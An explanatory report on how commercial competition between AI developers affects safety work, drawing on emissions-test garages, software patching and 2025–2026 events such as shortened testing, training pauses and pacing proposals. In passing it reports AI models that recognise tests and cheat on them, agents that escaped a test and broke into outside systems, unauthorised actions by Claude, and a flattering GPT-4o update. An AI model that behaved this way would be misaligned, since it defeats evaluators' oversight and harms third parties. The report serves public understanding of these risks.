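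The researchers counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for the year, the area, and the car's model, age and mileage.

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | 0.00 |
| At established garages | +0.07 |
| At garages in their first year | +0.29 |
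| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | No significant change |

The pattern is consistent with cheating, since competition made garages more lenient only with cars that were easier to cheat on. The effect was also stronger where garages had more to fear from losing a customer. Garages didn't become more lenient with owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch garages. New garages were desperate for business, as about three-quarters closed within two years, and they responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

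The effects are small. About 93 percent of cars passed, so an extra competitor led garages to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that they would otherwise have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no garage had a competitor nearby, about 2 percent more failures than the state recorded. The true number may be larger, because the first competitor appears to have about three times the effect of the average one.

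The researchers say they can't be certain that competition caused the difference. They also looked at 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Competition alone should not have affected pass rates at these facilities, yet the rate fell by about 0.8 points for each neighbouring garage, which suggests that crowded areas differ in other ways. Older cars also fail more often, so anything that raised pass rates in crowded areas could have affected older cars more.

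Other evidence makes it plausible that inspectors manipulate results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emissions standard. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rule changed, and that many cars probably did not become cleaner so quickly.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. They used emissions data that were more reliable than laboratory tests, which Volkswagen had cheated on by installing devices designed to detect a test and change how the car ran. AI models that can distinguish a test from real use create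 a similar problem for evaluators, even if no developer intended it.

The garages also suggest a danger in relying on outside evaluators of AI. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, a strict one may lose work to a lenient one, and adding more evaluators could weaken the tests. A government could reduce that risk by assigning evaluators or checking their work. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its garages in 2010, but it revoked only 66 licences and suspended 109.

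### When several companies share a flaw

Unlike New York's drivers, software buyers usually want problems fixed, because users are often the first victims if attackers can break into a program. They want its maker to release a repair, called a *patch*.

Products from different companies often have the same security flaw. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws that affected different numbers of companies and measured how long each company took to release a patch. Companies with the same flaw could be direct rivals or sell entirely different products. They found that both kinds of company affected the time to patch.

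Both direct rivals and companies in other markets might push a software maker to fix a flaw faster. Suppose two competing database products and an email product share a flaw. If one database maker fixes it in a week and the other takes a month, customers can compare them. If the email company patches first, attackers may study its patch and learn how to attack the databases, so both database makers have to hurry even though neither has beaten the other to a fix.

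A fixed price doesn't explain why the garages behaved so differently. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) models a market for web browsers in which users choose only on quality, which includes security. New York's drivers also had only quality to choose on, but to them a good garage was one that would pass their cars.

Patching software quickly is different from releasing it quickly, because the flawed software is already in use and a faster patch usually makes people safer. Arora and colleagues measured quality only after release. A company that patches quickly because customers are watching could have shipped the software too early for the same reason.

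### Three tests for the direction of the effect

These cases suggest three tests of whether competition will help or harm safety:

1. **Can buyers see the danger?** A company gains little from a safer product if customers can't tell that it is safer.
2. **Do buyers bear the danger?** New York's drivers could judge a garage's leniency fairly well, but most of the harm fell on other people. Better information would only have helped them find the most lenient garage.
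3. **Does an accident stop the firm's own sales?** If it does, the firm has a reason to prevent even harm that falls on outsiders. A power station that has to shut down after a fault earns nothing until it restarts, whoever the fault endangered.

The protein studies show why buyers have to reward safety as well as see it. Anyone can look up a structure's quality in the archive, but the team that published first still keeps most of the credit.

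The third test also depends on how likely a firm is to be caught and how far ahead it looks. New York garages could lose their licences for cheating, but few did. Losing future business was probably a weak threat to a new garage that might close within months anyway. An AI developer running out of money might be equally hard to deter.

No study here changed one of these conditions while holding the others constant, so the tests are a reasonable guess from a few industries. They also can't be used to predict how large an effect will be. The 2 percent in New York came from a market with audits and a computerised test, and cheating might have been much more common without them.

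### A wrong invoice and a cyberattack

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to prepare invoices, and the chatbot sometimes gets the total wrong. The company pays for these mistakes, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model. It will probably notice them and can switch to another developer, so competition should encourage accuracy even though an error wouldn't stop the first developer's sales.

That is less true of errors that users can't detect or don't mind. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom may be pleased to hear that it is harmless and never learn that the answer was wrong. Someone who wants to hear that they won an argument is more like the driver with a dirty car. These users bear at least part of the harm but may still choose the chatbot that causes it.

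Suppose an *AI agent*, a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, breaks into the computers of hundreds of hospitals. The customers who pay for the agent probably couldn't have seen the danger beforehand, and most of the victims aren't customers. Some buyers may even prefer an agent with fewer restrictions, because it refuses less of their legitimate work. On the first two tests, competition gives the developer little reason to prevent the attack and some reason to loosen its safeguards.

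The third test depends on the consequences that follow. If the developer expected its model to be taken off the market for months while rivals took its customers, competition would make that threat more serious and give the developer a strong reason to be careful. If it expected only a fine years later, it might accept the risk to release the model sooner. And if governments responded by restricting every developer equally, the careless one would bear only part of the losses it caused, much as in the race models where all firms share the same hazard.

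## What AI developers did about safety as rivals advanced

An AI developer's safety work can fall behind because the company is hurrying to beat a rival, or because the work itself gets harder. A test of whether a model can hack into a bank costs more to build than a test of whether it can add, even for a developer with no rivals. The record since 2023 is fairly good evidence that parts of safety work have fallen behind, but weaker evidence of the cause.

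### Days to test a model

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days, sometimes less than a week, to examine a new model. Testers of GPT-4 had six months in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called this "reckless". An OpenAI spokesperson suggested that the description was unfair and said the company's safety practices were still rigorous.

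A short safety test can miss dangerous capabilities. Testers found some in GPT-4 two months into testing, according to a source cited by Windows Central, and might never have found them if they'd had only a week. The same article cites a 2024 report that OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had tested the model. OpenAI could still have cancelled the party, but having sent the invitations must have made bad test results more awkward to deal with.

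Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that in July 2026 some testers were still complaining of getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

Both reports depend on testers' own accounts, and neither tracks testing time across a series of releases. GPT-4 is also a harsh comparison for later releases, because it was a large step up from the model before it, while many of them are small updates or cheaper versions of a model testers already know.

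Testing time can also shrink because companies release more models. Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from four companies between January and mid-November 2026, an average of about one a month per company. At that rate, a company that tested each model for six months would have about six in testing at any time.

Rivalry is an obvious possible reason for the shorter safety testing. City AM notes that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) mentions a former OpenAI researcher's warning about an arms race. When the best model typically leads for only about seven weeks, an extra month of testing could use up most of a lead. But this evidence is circumstantial. Even a monopolist would lose a month's sales by testing for another month, though a company with rivals also risks losing some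 of those customers permanently.

### Why more time wouldn't be enough

Some tests can no longer reliably measure the best models, no matter how much time testers have. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026, it said its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

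Axios describes the same problem in cybersecurity, where many leading models now get high scores on routine tests. If every model scores 95 percent, the test can't show which one is more dangerous. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that high scores may also mean companies are training their models on the test.

Harder tests are expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, which builds evaluations, for a more difficult version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million and lose much of its value once the flaws became public.

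Axios also reports that testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says models have started to cheat more and to detect when someone is testing them.

Most of these problems would remain if there were only one developer. Neither the price of an unpublished flaw nor a model's ability to recognise a test depends on how many companies build AI. Competition might explain some of the limits on testers' access, because computing power given to them can't be used to serve customers or train the next model.

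Chan says testers get short testing windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. New York's garages had a similar reason to please the drivers whose cars they inspected. A monopoly could make this worse, since a tester who annoyed the only developer would have no other models to test.

Delaying a model's release would also not prevent harm that the model causes before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into other companies' systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a badly aligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, the time between training and release is becoming a less useful measure of caution.

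### Moving staff to safety

The figures that developers have disclosed are mostly about staff being reassigned, though the share of a company's staff or computing power that goes to safety would be a better measure of effort. After two incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pre-training researchers switched to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security targets before going back to its old work.

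In November, Anthropic also announced that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These numbers are substantial, but calculating the share of staff working on safety would also require the company's total headcount and the number who already worked on safety.

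Whether competition crowds out safety work also depends on the type of work. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, so that their weights are harder to steal, and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because stolen weights could help a rival, and to work on reliability and privacy, which customers notice. There is more reason to worry about alignment and the monitoring of models inside the company, which customers can't see.

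AI can make some safety work faster. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments. The agents found flaws the company hadn't known about, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

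So better models don't have to widen the gap between capability and safety. However, an escape test has an unusually clear result, because the agent either gets out or it doesn't. Researchers have a much harder time telling whether a model would behave well when it thought nobody was watching, and more agents may not help if they have the same fault.

Developers acknowledge that some of their safety work is behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On the same day, OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. That difficulty would be a problem even without competition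 from Anthropic or Google.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Company rules provide more direct evidence about competition, because they sometimes mention rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached its second version on 15 April 2025, days after the Financial Times report. When it announced the changes, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to:

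- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. A sensible defence is that if anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model may inconvenience honest customers without stopping many criminals.

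But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet the more reckless the rival is. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50 percent. OpenAI could argue that most criminals will use the rival's model anyway, lower its own rate to 60 percent and still be more protective than the rival. A third company could then make the same argument, so one careless company could lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met its own conditions.

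The clause shows that OpenAI expected a rival's behaviour to affect its own safeguards, but not that OpenAI has ever lowered them. The requirement to announce any adjustment should make changes easier to notice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with newer laws, says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the clearest sign of competitive pressure in the record, because the policy now depends on the company's position in the race. It also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

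Yet Anthropic paused some of its training within months of dropping the pledge. A company can therefore do more or less than it has promised in writing.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a more ambiguous case. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval. Pleasing users is a way of competing for them, but a monopolist also wants customers to enjoy its product, so the case isn't good evidence that a rival caused the problem. It does show that training on users' approval can make a model less honest, and that a company may reverse course when users can notice the fault.

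### Pauses in the middle of the race

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some training twice in the second half of 2026, while competing for the same business customers.

| Company | When | What stopped | How long | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | A security incident |
| Anthropic | Summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two security incidents |
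| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A security incident |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

In August, OpenAI also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic then became the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

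These cases count against the idea that no company can risk slowing down while its rivals keep going. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", although it gives no figure. The claim is plausible, since a company that stops training for 11 days gives its rivals that time to catch up or pull ahead.

But three of the four pauses followed incidents. After a security breach, a company has selfish reasons to stop, because another breach could bring lawsuits, drive away customers or provoke new laws. The pauses fit the theory that firms hold back when the danger to themselves is large. They are weaker evidence that a company would slow down to protect outsiders before anything had gone wrong.

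The pauses after incidents were short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Axios had written in September that both companies were slowing some training and some releases, "but neither is stopping".

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to release that model in October and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. OpenAI reported that the replacement showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, so it wasn't safer on every measure.

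Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from customers from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Holding a model back protects the public from misuse and costs the company sales, but it needn't slow down work on the next model, because the developer can still use the unreleased one in its own research.

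### A delay that outsiders can't check

Anthropic's delay from November to January is the most interesting of the four because no incident forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial" in such a close race. The delay is nearly as long as the typical lead, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

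Tech Trenches, a critical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pre-training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. The blog still believes that the company postponed something. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same documents, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

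A six-week delay to pre-training may set the finished model back by less than six weeks. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so its customers still got a new model.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, as Tech Trenches notes, so the rise doesn't show whether investors expected the delay to cost much.

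Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety, alignment and security. The wait limits how the company uses a new model internally, which holding back a release does not do.

The effect is probably small. If a company trains such a model every four months, two weeks is about 12 percent of that cycle, and its researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, or half to three-quarters of that cycle. Someone would also have to decide which research counts as safety work, and under the voluntary rule Anthropic decides this itself.

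### Competing for researchers

Rivalry can encourage caution if the people companies want to hire care about safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

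Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and he offers no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then get a false impression of what attracts staff.

Still, recruitment plausibly rewards some safety work that customers ignore. Unlike customers, researchers can ask their future colleagues how seriously the company takes alignment. The effect should be strongest for practices that are easy to describe in a job interview.

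Amodei also admits that the strategy has a drawback. Being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies, but it also speeds up the field. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it.

### Asking for a slowdown that binds everyone

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic also wanted a global arrangement. A pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

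In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios later reported more than 1,200 signatories.

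The letter is useful evidence because the signatories, as company insiders, can see pressures that outsiders can't. But they chose to sign, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, and the claim that no company can stop alone is of some use to a company that wants to keep going. The signatories describe pressure against slowing down, which isn't the same as reporting that managers have cut safety work to go faster.

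Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals quickly endorsed it. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who heads xAI's successor SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

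Amodei had called for evaluators to work inside each company with the kind of access employees have, for democratic governments and industry to control the pace together, and for the United States to seek cooperation with China. His November essay proposes an American law with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- evaluators inside each company
- limits on how fast AI can improve itself
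- rules on the overall pace of frontier development

In its November statement, OpenAI instead proposes limits on how capable AI can become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the number.

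A numerical score for how well a model predicts text makes it easier to compare companies, provided they all use the same text and method. But post-training can make a model much more useful without improving its score, so a developer might stay below a threshold while its product became more capable. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations as well, and wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can monitor the model.

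OpenAI also says it increasingly has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers keep to comparable standards. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can race in secret, so it could help if developers shared information about the standards they follow, even before anyone agrees on a speed limit.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect the companies want rules that keep newcomers out. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had already told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

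Anthropic has since partly met Sacks's challenge, if its account of the delay is accurate. OpenAI's September pause is a weaker answer because an incident prompted it.

The suspicion is stronger for some proposals than for others. A $10 million audit is a nuisance to a company worth a trillion dollars but could put a start-up out of business. A limit on only the most capable models would initially restrict the leaders and give followers time to catch up. Leaders might still welcome it if it spared them an expensive contest with one another. A company can benefit from a rule that also makes the public safer, so its motives for supporting the rule don't show whether the rule is good.

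### Would China take the lead?

Amodei partly accepts the objection that Chinese developers might keep going while American ones slowed down. In his September essay, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, and that if they slow down more, Chinese projects will overtake them.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States has more room to slow down than this suggests, because Chinese companies advance partly by following American ones. They distil American models, copy methods that already work and pick up ideas that leak out. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely.

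The effect depends on how American developers slow down. If they hold back finished models for six months, Chinese companies also have to wait for new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because the American companies would keep building better models in private.

Limits on computing power would slow AI research. According to ChinaTalk, they would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each advance takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so giving up a large share of that power would delay progress less than one might expect.

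Suppose a company's computing power grows fourfold each year. Permanently giving up a quarter of that power would put the company about two and a half months behind its original schedule, and giving up half would put it six months behind.

Half would therefore use up almost the whole American lead unless Chinese companies slowed down too. They probably would slow down somewhat, because they would have less to copy, but ChinaTalk's figure for how much they depend on American work is an estimate of something nobody has observed. The argument also holds only if they can't steal the unreleased models, so better security for model weights, one of the two main purposes of Anthropic's delay, would make a slowdown less risky.

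### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. According to Amodei, it also recommends steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside each company.

The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. A company that spent months fixing the problems its auditors found could lose customers to one that ignored its own auditors. The accord provides no legal penalty for ignoring them, so it does little to change the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. Amodei wrote in November that legislation is the only way to ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News.

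Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators inside the company. thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that tests and audits will matter much unless somebody can act on a bad result. But even an evaluator who couldn't stop a training run could check when Anthropic originally planned to start its next one.
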